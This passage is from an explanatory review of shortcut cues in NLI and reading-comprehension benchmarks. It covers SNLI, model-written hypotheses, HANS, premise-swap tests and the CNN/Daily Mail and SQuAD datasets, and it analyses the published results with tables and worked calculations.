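### Repeated phrases

The models used the same shortcuts as people, but much more often. GPT-4's most frequent cue for contradiction is "swimming", which occurs in 16,281 hypotheses. Of these, 92% are contradictions, which make up about a third of all the contradictions GPT-4 wrote. By comparison, "sleeping" occurs in about 3% of the contradictions in the matching part of SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" just as often.

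For entailment, GPT-4 and Llama wrote about a "person" or an "activity". Their neutral hypotheses described people practising for something or having fun, and GPT-4 also often turned strangers into friends, couples or teams. Mistral often used "may" or "could" in neutral hypotheses, and at least 98% of its hypotheses with either word are neutral, so these words almost always reveal the label.

Part of the explanation is probably that SNLI had about 2,500 writers with different habits, while each machine-written dataset had only one. The model also had no record of its earlier answers, so it had no way to adjust after writing thousands of sentences about people swimming. The page that warned human workers against reusing sentences couldn't help, because the model handled each caption separately.

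The sampling settings may have made the repetition worse. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to its probability. Proebsting and Poliak set the temperature to 0.75, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.75 and rescales the results. A token that was three times as probable as another then becomes about 4.3 times as probable. They also excluded the least probable tokens. These settings help keep the text sensible but also favour the model's usual phrases.

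The model-written hypotheses give somewhat better evidence of priming than the human-written ones. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) pointed out in an earlier version of the work, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, that many give-away words also appear in the prompt. The sample true sentence begins with "There", and 99% of Mistral's 16,707 hypotheses with "There" are entailments. "The", "sitting" and "couch" appear in the sample sentence "The pets are sitting on a couch", and all three signal contradiction in Mistral's data. "Catch" appears in the sample sentence about puppies and a stick, and 95% of Llama's hypotheses with that word are neutral.

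"There" is not as strong a cue in the human data, so the models may have copied the examples more closely than people did. Language models are known to repeat features of their prompts. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, so they could not check whether a different example would have produced different cues. A simple test would be to replace the dogs and the field with a chef in a kitchen, for example.

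### Cues that carry over from one writer to another

Proebsting and Poliak also tested each classifier on the other writers' hypotheses. The table gives the scores for BERT, which was trained and tested without premises.

| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on people (SNLI) | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
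| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Every score is well above the one third expected from guessing, so some cues are common to all four writers. Oddly, a classifier trained on human hypotheses did much better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on other human ones (72%). GPT-4 seems to use the same methods as people but more consistently, so cues that are only moderately reliable in SNLI are very reliable in its text.

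GPT-4 might also have learned these habits from SNLI itself, which had been public for years. Proebsting and Poliak measured the word overlap between each machine-written hypothesis and the human one for the same caption and label, from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical sets of words). GPT-4's average was 0.20. This makes large-scale copying unlikely, but a model could learn SNLI's style without reproducing its sentences. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to include models with public training data, which would have helped settle this, but those models did not write accurate entailments.

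The stereotypes also appeared in hypotheses written by language models. In GPT-4's hypotheses, the words most associated with "woman" include "oven", "cookies" and "baking", while "man" is associated with "suit" and "mowing". Some associations went against the stereotypes, such as "woman" with "scientist" in entailments by Llama and Mistral. Associations with race were unclear, perhaps because the models mentioned race much less often than people did.

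### How far the results apply to newer data

The three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately analysed their output without any filtering. Many projects have people or programs remove poor examples from machine-written data before using it, so these results show the effect of simply replacing crowd workers with a language model and are not typical scores for machine-written datasets. Filtering out wrong labels would not be enough to remove the cues, though, because GPT-4's labels were already more accurate than SNLI's.

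SEA-NLI, which GPT-5.2 wrote, doesn't show whether newer models leave fewer cues. The models in its final hypothesis-only check were not trained on the dataset, so they could not have learned to recognize a pattern such as repeated mentions of people swimming.

Román Jaimes had GPT-5 mini rewrite the premises of SNLI items, choosing words that would change the label, and left the hypotheses unchanged. In one item, the premise is about two boys jumping on a trampoline, and the hypothesis is "The boys are outside". Adding "inside" to the premise turns the entailment into a contradiction. GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged every new premise, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both accepted.

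The resulting test set has 468 original items, all with strong word cues, and 468 rewritten ones. Each hypothesis appears twice with different labels, so no hypothesis-only classifier can get more than 50%. One trained on SNLI got 49.3%, almost the highest score possible. Román Jaimes compares this with the majority baseline of 41.7% and calls it a collapse, but the classifier was still using the cues, which could help with only one item in each pair.

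This method prevents phrases the model overuses from revealing the label through the hypothesis, but they could still reveal it through the premise. A word such as "inside" or "alone" might become common in rewritten premises with a particular label. A premise-only baseline, trained on some of the rewritten items and tested on others, could detect this.

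## What a partial-input score does and does not show about models

The hypothesis-only scores show that a program can solve much of SNLI from cues in the hypothesis, but not whether a model that is also given the premise relies on those cues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine a person learning a task from examples that contain give-aways. If a teacher withholds the premises, the learner has to use the give-aways, but a learner who has the premises may still work out how to do the task properly.

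To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue or the text around it and see whether the answers change. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this for models that look for the error in the record of an AI agent's work. It moves one cue in the record but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. The first attempt to settle the question in NLI only divided the existing test items into groups, without changing their text.

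### Easy and Hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into Easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and Hard items, which it did not. They then trained three of the best models of the time, DAM, ESIM and DIIN, on complete pairs and scored them on both subsets. DAM matches words in the premise with similar words in the hypothesis and ignores word order. ESIM also uses word order, and DIIN was the most accurate of the three.

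| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The MultiNLI scores are for the matched test set, and those for the mismatched set are within a point of them. The overall score is an average of the other two, weighted by the size of each subset. For DAM on SNLI, where 67% of the items are Easy, this gives

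0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 ≈ 84.8,

which agrees with the reported 84.7% apart from rounding.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress, and that models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis". They pointed out that most of the models' correct answers are on Easy items, but this is partly because most of the items are Easy. DAM gets 73% of its correct answers from Easy items, while a model equally good on both subsets would get 67%.

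The drop on Hard items is more informative, though some drop was inevitable. Hard items are the ones whose cues misled a classifier, so any model that gives those cues weight will do worse on these items. A model that always agreed with the classifier would score 100% on Easy items and 0% on Hard ones, and random guessing would score about 33% on both. DAM scored 69.4% on Hard items, far above what either would score, so it must have been using the premises.

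A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose that a model copies the classifier's answer on a share r of the items, and on the rest uses both sentences with accuracy a. Then

Easy = r + (1 − r) · a and Hard = (1 − r) · a,

so r is the difference between the two scores. For DAM, r is 0.23 on SNLI and about 0.30 on MultiNLI. Real models weigh cues and premises together instead of switching between them, so these are not measurements. They do suggest that "heavily" is too strong for SNLI, where on this reckoning DAM would be using both sentences for about three quarters of the items.

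Even 0.23 may be too high, because Hard items could also be harder for reasons unrelated to cues. When SNLI's labellers overruled the writer of a hypothesis, the wording still contained cues to the writer's intended label. The classifier will tend to get such items wrong, which puts them in the Hard subset, and competent readers probably disagree on them. Having people label both subsets would test this, but Gururangan and colleagues compared only models.

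Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, provide a partial substitute. They scored several methods on 276 Easy and 285 Hard items from SNLI. One method generates an image of the premise, measures how well each of three hypotheses fits the image, and labels the best fit as entailment and the worst as contradiction. This method isn't trained on NLI data, so it can't have learned SNLI's cues.

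| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for NLI | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o, not trained on the task by the researchers | 96.3% | 85.6% |
| Fit to a generated picture | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Word overlap with the premise | 39.1% | 44.6% |

The Hard items were barely harder for the picture method, although the gap grew to 6.5 points with a different image generator. This suggests that RoBERTa's 15.8-point drop comes largely from cues. GPT-4o's 10.7-point drop is harder to interpret. SNLI had been public for nine years when OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model may have learned the cues too. Alternatively, the disputable labels may have lowered its score on the Hard items.

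Ignatev and colleagues point out that a model may use the premise even on Easy items, which don't require it. They therefore replaced every premise with "Something is happening", which entails and contradicts almost nothing. A model that relied on the premise would answer "neutral" nearly every time and score about a third on both subsets. RoBERTa scored 51.4% on Easy items and 28.1% on Hard ones, so it was evidently using cues in the hypotheses. But its score on Easy items had been 98.9% with the original premises, so it had been using those premises for many of them.

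### Changing one word

New test items can isolate a weakness in a way that splitting an old test set can't. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gave an entailment. Every replacement word already occurred in SNLI's training set. After three workers checked each pair, 8,193 remained.

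Glockner and colleagues estimated that people would get 94.1% of these items right, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's test set. Models trained on SNLI, however, scored much lower on these items than on that test set.

| Model | SNLI test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| Residual encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet rules alone | – | 85.8% |

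WordNet is a database of relations between words, such as synonyms and opposites. The two methods that use it scored high, which suggests that the other models mainly lacked knowledge of word meanings.

Because 7,164 of the items are contradictions, always answering "contradiction" would get 87.4%, more than any program in the table. Glockner and colleagues warn that this imbalance makes the set unsuitable as a main benchmark, but it also makes the failures easier to interpret. The models were failing to recognise contradictions between sentences that look almost identical, rather than guessing. Yet ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym items right. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models did so well on synonyms because the sentences shared so many words, not because they recognised the synonyms.

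ESIM could learn individual contrasts when the training data included them. Its accuracy was only 40.2% on items whose two contrasting words had never appeared in a training contradiction, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. Accuracy rose to 70.6% with one to four such examples and to 98.5% with at least 100. It was 96.1% on colours, which photo captions often mention, but 3.3% on planets.

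So a high SNLI score overstated what these models had learned about words. This supports Gururangan and colleagues' general conclusion, but it is weak evidence that the models relied on the cues a hypothesis-only classifier uses. A model could ignore "sleeping" and "nobody" entirely and still fail to distinguish Mars from Venus.

### HANS: sentences that share all their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested directly whether models use a particular cue. They suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. Their test set, HANS, covers three versions of this shortcut:

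- Lexical overlap: the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, in any order. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

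For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%.

There was good reason to expect models to learn the lexical overlap shortcut from MultiNLI. In its training set, 2,158 examples support the shortcut and 261 contradict it, so the shortcut is right in 89% of these cases. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis (for example, "I don't care" and "I care"). A model could handle these by learning about negation and still use the shortcut for everything else.

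McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: DAM, ESIM, BERT and SPINN, which uses each sentence's grammatical structure. On HANS, all four were nearly always right when the answer was entailment, but most of their scores were below 10% when it was non-entailment. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Its best results on non-entailment included 49% on clauses that follow "if" and similar words.

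This pattern is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy. If the sentences were just strange or difficult, a model would make mistakes on both entailments and non-entailments. To score close to 0% where guessing gets 50%, it has to be relying on something that consistently leads to the wrong answer. Crowd workers averaged 76%, so HANS is not easy, but unlike the models, they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

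A hypothesis-only model can't detect this cue, or any other overlap between the two sentences. Yet this cue was one of the strongest shortcuts that models learned from MultiNLI. Common sense about doctors and actors doesn't help either, because McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order.

The models were capable of doing better. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. DAM, which has no access to word order, still failed where word order mattered. BERT transferred some of what it learned to sentence types missing from the added examples, but it scored 0% on entailments from passive sentences, perhaps because it had learned to label every example with a passive premise as non-entailment.

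The original result has held up. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT with ordinary training averages 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three types of non-entailment. The 9.5% is for lexical overlap and had a standard deviation of almost 10 points across the three training runs.

### Why a failing baseline does not clear a dataset

Feng and colleagues argue that a failing partial-input baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is free of cues, because a cue may appear only when the parts of the input are combined. HANS is a practical example of this problem.

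Researchers built two datasets to show that a dataset can be easy to solve with a simple cue even when a partial-input baseline fails. For the first, they copied each SNLI item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different answers, so it can do no better than chance, while a model with the full input can read the answer from the premise. A premise-only baseline would reveal this cue, so they built a second dataset in which neither the premise nor the hypothesis alone predicts the label.

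In that dataset, every premise starts with one of the code words A, C and E, and every hypothesis with one of B, D and F. The two code words together determine the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

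Each label appears once in every row and once in every column. If the nine combinations are equally common, then

P(entailment | A) = P(neutral | A) = P(contradiction | A) = 1/3,

and the same holds for each of the other five code words. To isolate the effect, Feng and colleagues also describe a version that contains only the nine pairs of code words and no sentences. Hypothesis-only and premise-only models can then only guess. A model that sees both code words can get every item right by memorising nine combinations, without knowing any English.

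No crowd worker writes in code, so the question is whether real datasets have cues of this type. Feng and colleagues looked for one in SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only BERT model a single extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. That is 15% of the way to a perfect score:

(74.6 − 70.1) / (100 − 70.1) ≈ 0.15.

The extra word let the model solve one item whose hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". Given that sentence and "camera", the last noun of the premise, the model correctly predicted a contradiction. The most similar training items included children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses in which a child cries. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact, since no person would take the word "camera" to contradict a boy's crying. One could reply that people tend to smile at cameras, so the noun carries some real information about the scene.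 Either way, the model got answers right without seeing the rest of the premise, and a hypothesis-only baseline would not have revealed this.

Even if Chomphooyod and colleagues had trained a classifier on SEA-NLI's hypotheses alone and it had failed, this would not show that the dataset requires a model to reason over both sentences. A model might use both only to count the words they share.

### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

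Srikanth and Rudinger's objection concerns successful baselines. They trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI's hypotheses alone, which scored 70%, and another on complete pairs, which scored 91%. They then tested whether the second model would drop the answer suggested by the hypothesis when the premise called for a different one.

The researchers selected test items that a simple model could solve, either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a classifier that used counts of words and short phrases from both sentences. These items are the most likely to contain cues. One researcher rewrote the premises of 300 of them so that a different label became correct, and left the hypotheses unchanged. For example, one hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl walks an ox in a lush green field, so the correct label is contradiction. In the new premise, the ox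 carries her through the middle of the Sahara, so the correct label is entailment. The other researcher labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the two agreed well.

A model that ignored the premises would keep giving the old answers and get nearly everything wrong. RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited items was as follows, with 50 items for each change of label:

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
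|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. The classifier based on word and phrase counts got 16%, so the edits had not introduced an obvious new word that gave the answer away. Srikanth and Rudinger got similar results on another 300 items from a related task, where a model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa got about 75% on those items, where chance is 50%.

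They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", enough to show that a model might be ignoring the premise but not that it is. The table supports this for most changes of label, but it also contains evidence that the model sometimes does ignore the premise. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test set but only 73% here, and it recognised fewer than half of the neutral hypotheses that had become entailments. It may have kept treating an added detail, such as a purpose, as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise confirmed it. The edited items might also be harder. Still, the results support "often they don't" rather than the title's "they don't".

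Rewriting premises by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automatically replaced each premise with one from a random other item. The new premise is usually unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right answer is neutral. They counted how often a model changed its answer after the swap, using only items it had first labelled entailment or contradiction.

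The results depended heavily on the dataset. Models trained on RTE, a small NLI dataset, changed their answer at least 97% of the time. Those trained on MultiNLI did so between 47% and 82% of the time, so they often still predicted that a hypothesis followed from, or contradicted, an unrelated sentence. This result is less favourable than Srikanth and Rudinger's, but it comes from a different dataset. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because its captions are so alike that a random premise often contradicts the hypothesis. In a sample of 50 swapped pairs, only 70% were actually neutral.

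They also compared these results with partial-input scores. Where the partial-input baseline was within 10 points of the majority baseline, models nearly always detected the swap. Where it was much higher, the score predicted little about whether they would. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet models trained on the full input detected more than 95% of the swaps. A high partial-input score is therefore a reason to test a model, but it can't replace the test.

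Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the premise swap has its own limitation. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that relies only on word overlap will change its answer and appear to take the premise's meaning into account. Such a model could score almost perfectly on this test and fail HANS.

### Large language models

Even a large language model given only instructions and a few examples sometimes ignores the premise. Elazar and colleagues found that GPT-3 detected 92.9% of the swaps on MultiNLI with no examples but only 62.0% with nine, although its ordinary accuracy improved. They suggest that the model may have memorised MultiNLI labels during its original training. That would explain high accuracy with little use of the premise, but it less easily explains why adding examples reduced the detection rate.

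In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found that in four NLI datasets, the verb phrase in an entailed hypothesis tends to be more common in English than the one in its premise. They split the Levy/Holt test set into pairs that follow this pattern and pairs that go against it, and scored several models by AUC, the percent chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen entailment above a randomly chosen non-entailment. Guessing would score 50.

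| Model | Pairs that follow the pattern | Pairs that go against it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on inference data | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on inference data | 85.3 | 69.7 |

All the models did better on pairs where the pattern held. Further training added 11 points to the 8B model's score on those pairs and less than 1 on the others, which suggests that much of what it learned was the pattern. The larger model's scores changed little.

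This pattern reflects a real feature of language, so calling it an artifact would be too simple. Whispering to someone entails talking to them, and general verbs like "talk" are more common than specific ones like "whisper". Cheng and colleagues confirmed this in WordNet, where the broader verb in a pair is about three times as frequent on average. The cue is still unreliable, like the yellow color of bananas in VQA. A hypothesis-only model would also miss part of the pattern, which depends on comparing the two sentences, because it receives only one of them.

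Newer and larger models do better on HANS than BERT did, but they still make many errors. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, given no examples, Qwen3-235B scores 76.2% and Gemma 3 27B scores 73.7%, compared with 52.4% for BERT in *UNMASK*. Qwen's score is about the same as that of McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers, and well below that of their linguists.

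Sun and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.1 leans towards particular labels. They gave it 3,000 MultiNLI items in which the two sentences were very similar in meaning, with equal numbers of each label. It answered "entailment" for 40.7% of them and "neutral" for 24.0%. On 3,000 items with dissimilar sentences, it answered "neutral" for 44.0%. An unbiased model would choose each label about 33% of the time. Some of these answers may be defensible, since MultiNLI's own labels are not always right, but the errors are in the direction one would expect from a model that partly uses similarity as a cue.

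Their main experiment combined several cues to entailment in each item: a short hypothesis, high word overlap, similar meaning, a word like "might", and a man in an occupation that is mostly male. One set of 6,000 items has three of these cues per item and another has all five. The models' accuracy, with and without extended reasoning before the answer, was:

| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
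|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Sun and colleagues take the low scores in the last two columns as proof that simple cues become much more harmful in combination, but there is a problem with the items labelled neutral. Their premises describe someone with a unisex name, such as Alex, and their hypotheses say what "he" might do. The only reason the hypothesis isn't entailed is that Alex could be a woman. Most readers would take "he" to mean Alex, and SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event would encourage that reading.

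A model that read the pronoun this way and made no other mistakes would get every neutral item wrong and score 66.7%, since a third of the items are neutral. All the five-cue scores are slightly below that, so the pronoun could account for most of the errors. It might also explain why reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by 17 points with three cues but by only 1 with five, since more reasoning can correct a careless inference but doesn't settle whom "he" refers to.

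Models also answer inconsistently for reasons other than cues. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) replaced a word shared by the premise and hypothesis with the same new word in both. This preserves the label and the overlap between the sentences, so a model that relied on overlap could still do so. The models' average accuracy on these variants was close to their accuracy on the original items. But when the researchers counted an item as solved only if a model got a large enough share of its variants right, scores dropped considerably, both for models trained on NLI and for the two language models tested, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some errors on specially written test sets may therefore come from a general sensitivity to wording rather than from a cue that has stopped working.

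## Reading comprehension with the question or the passage removed

In the Story Cloze Test and SNLI, the cues came largely from people writing sentences to fit a given label. In many reading-comprehension datasets, a program instead makes the questions from existing text, or people write questions whose answers are already in the passage. These datasets also have shortcuts, because the rules for choosing passages, blanks and candidate answers leave patterns in the data.

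### Questions made from news summaries

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made more than a million questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles without paying anyone to write them. Both outlets publish short bullet points with their articles. A program replaced one entity (a person, place or other named thing) in a bullet point with a blank, and a model had to fill the blank using the article. In the question "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", X is Oisin Tymon.

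The designers foresaw that a model could answer some questions without the article. The Daily Mail writes about beating cancer so often, for example, that a model can complete "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X" from that pattern alone. The designers therefore anonymised the data, replacing every entity with a code such as "ent212" and reshuffling the codes each time a model loaded an item, so that nothing a model learned about a name in one article could help with another. They wrote that performance on this data "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

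But anonymising an entity doesn't hide how often it occurs. Bullet points tend to be about the people at the centre of a story, and the most frequent entity in the article is the answer to 30.5% of the CNN questions, even though an article mentions about 26 entities on average.

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) first tested a program that ranked the entities using eight types of simple feature, such as how often an entity occurs, how early it appears, and whether the words next to it match the words next to the blank. It got 67.9% of the CNN test questions right, compared with 63.8% for the best of Hermann and colleagues' neural networks. Removing the neighbouring-word match lowered accuracy most, from 67.1% to 60.5% on the development questions. Removing frequency lowered it to 63.7%.

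Their second program was a neural network that compares the question with every position in the article. If q is a vector for the question and pᵢ is a vector for the word at position i and its surroundings, the network calculates

αᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qᵀWpᵢ) and o = Σ αᵢpᵢ,

where W is a table of learned weights. The αᵢ are largest where the network finds the closest match to the question, so o mainly describes those places. The network then picks the entity that fits o best. It scored 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail.

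Chen and colleagues also read 100 of the CNN questions to find out what each one required.

| What the question requires | Questions | First program correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the same words in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Inferring the answer from a partial match | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
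| Unanswerable because of errors in linking names | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |

The neural network answered 70 of the first 75 questions correctly and 4 of the other 25, so there was little left to gain. Only two questions required information from more than one sentence, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can follow a whole article. Calling the entire score an artifact would be unfair, though, because recognising a paraphrase takes some knowledge of word meanings.

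The table also shows that anonymising spoiled 8 of the 100 questions, because the program that replaced the names made mistakes about which words referred to the same person. Chen and colleagues add that people sometimes can't answer a question once the names are gone.

Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Who did What*, kept the real names and tried to remove the cues by other means. They blanked out a person's name in the first sentence of one news article, then used a search engine to find another article about the same events to serve as the passage. The candidate answers are people named in the second article, about 3.5 per question. Before filtering, always choosing the most frequently mentioned person got 61% right, and choosing the first person mentioned got 60%. The researchers then discarded half the questions so that these two rules and two simple language models scored no better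 than chance, about 32%, on the remaining questions.

### Scrambling half of the input

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested question-only and passage-only models on five benchmarks. They replaced the withheld question or passage with uninformative text so that they could use existing networks unchanged. For the passage-only models, they kept each passage with its answer but assigned the questions at random. For the question-only models, they randomised the passages. Where a network had to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words.

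| Benchmark | Network | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | Memory network | 35.0% | 29.1% | 24.1% |
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated-Attention Reader | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Memory network | 37.6% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Gated-Attention Reader | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
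| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Who-did-What | Gated-Attention Reader | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | Gated-Attention Reader | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. The model chooses from ten words of the same part of speech. On verbs and prepositions, the question-only model did slightly better than the one with the full input. This is unsurprising, since the rest of a sentence usually shows which preposition is missing. *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (2016) had already excluded verbs and prepositions because simple language models did as well on them as people. The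 designers created this cue by blanking out words that are easy to guess from the sentence's grammar.

On Who-did-What, the passage-only model scored 52.2%, well above chance, so discarding half the questions had not removed all the cues. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model memorised facts about particular people. One question asks which player the Tottenham manager may let go "if the Bulgaria striker makes it clear he is unhappy", and the choices are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov. Anyone who knows that Berbatov is Bulgarian can answer without the article. Training on a larger, less strictly filtered set raised the question-only score from 41.8% to 50.0%, which is consistent with memorisation.

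Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN to be the most carefully designed of the fill-in benchmarks, and credited its anonymised entities. The raw scores exaggerate its advantage, because a CNN article offers about 26 candidates and guessing would get only about 4%. A fairer measure is how far the passage-only model got from chance towards the full model's score:

CNN: (38.3 − 4) / (77.8 − 4) ≈ 0.46

Who-did-What: (52.2 − 32) / (67.0 − 32) ≈ 0.58.

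CNN still comes out ahead, but not by much. Choosing the most frequent entity would account for most of its passage-only score.

### When the full model is weak

The fifth benchmark, bAbI, has 20 artificial tasks generated from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. In a typical passage, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the model has to give the football's location. Kaushik and Lipton report that passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks, counting one that their table rounds to 50%. These scores are hard to judge because 50% is chance on a task with two possible answers, and they don't give majority baselines.

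| bAbI task | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| 3 | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| 13 | 94% | 18% | 94% |
| 16 | 48% | 26% | 47% |
| 18 | 93% | 91% | 53% |
| 20 | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Tasks 13 and 20 clearly don't require the question, and task 18 hardly requires the passage. Kaushik and Lipton list tasks 3 and 16 among those where the passage-only model matches the full one, but the full model did badly on both. On task 3, it scored 21 points lower than the passage-only model, although it could have done at least as well by ignoring the questions. According to Chen and colleagues, other researchers had reached near-perfect accuracy on all the tasks. The passage-only score of 47% on task 16 is about 50 points below that level, though only one point from the full model's score.

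The same problem appears in the Children's Book Test, where two networks answered identical questions. When the missing word is a name, adding the passage raises accuracy by 6 points for the memory network but by 24 for the Gated-Attention Reader. Kaushik and Lipton also concluded that only the last of the 20 sentences is needed for comparable accuracy, based on another memory network that got 22.6% on names with all 20 sentences and 22.8% with just the last. The Gated-Attention Reader got 74.9% with the full passage, so that memory network may have been unable to use the other 19 sentences.

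### Why low scores on SQuAD did not settle the matter

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, seemed to be the exception. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed crowd workers paragraphs from Wikipedia. They asked the workers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and mark the answers in the text. They encouraged the workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. A program has to mark its answer in the paragraph, and the F1 score gives partial credit for words that the answer shares with the right one. QANet, one of the best networks at the time, got an F1 of 79.1 with the full input, 4.0 with the question alone and 14.8 with the passage alone. Kaushik and Lipton called the benchmark "unusually carefully-designed".

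Neither low score is strong evidence that answer cues were absent. In the question-only test, the passage was random words with the answers to several questions scattered among them. The network had to find where an answer began and ended without normal sentences around it, so it could fail even if the question strongly suggested the answer.

The passage-only score has a low ceiling. SQuAD has 107,785 questions on about 23,000 paragraphs, or roughly 4.6 per paragraph. A model that isn't given the right question can do no better than settle on one answer per paragraph. If the answers all differ, it will be exactly right at most

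1 / 4.6 ≈ 22%

of the time. QANet was exactly right 10.9% of the time, about half the maximum, so it had evidently learned something about which phrases people like to ask about.

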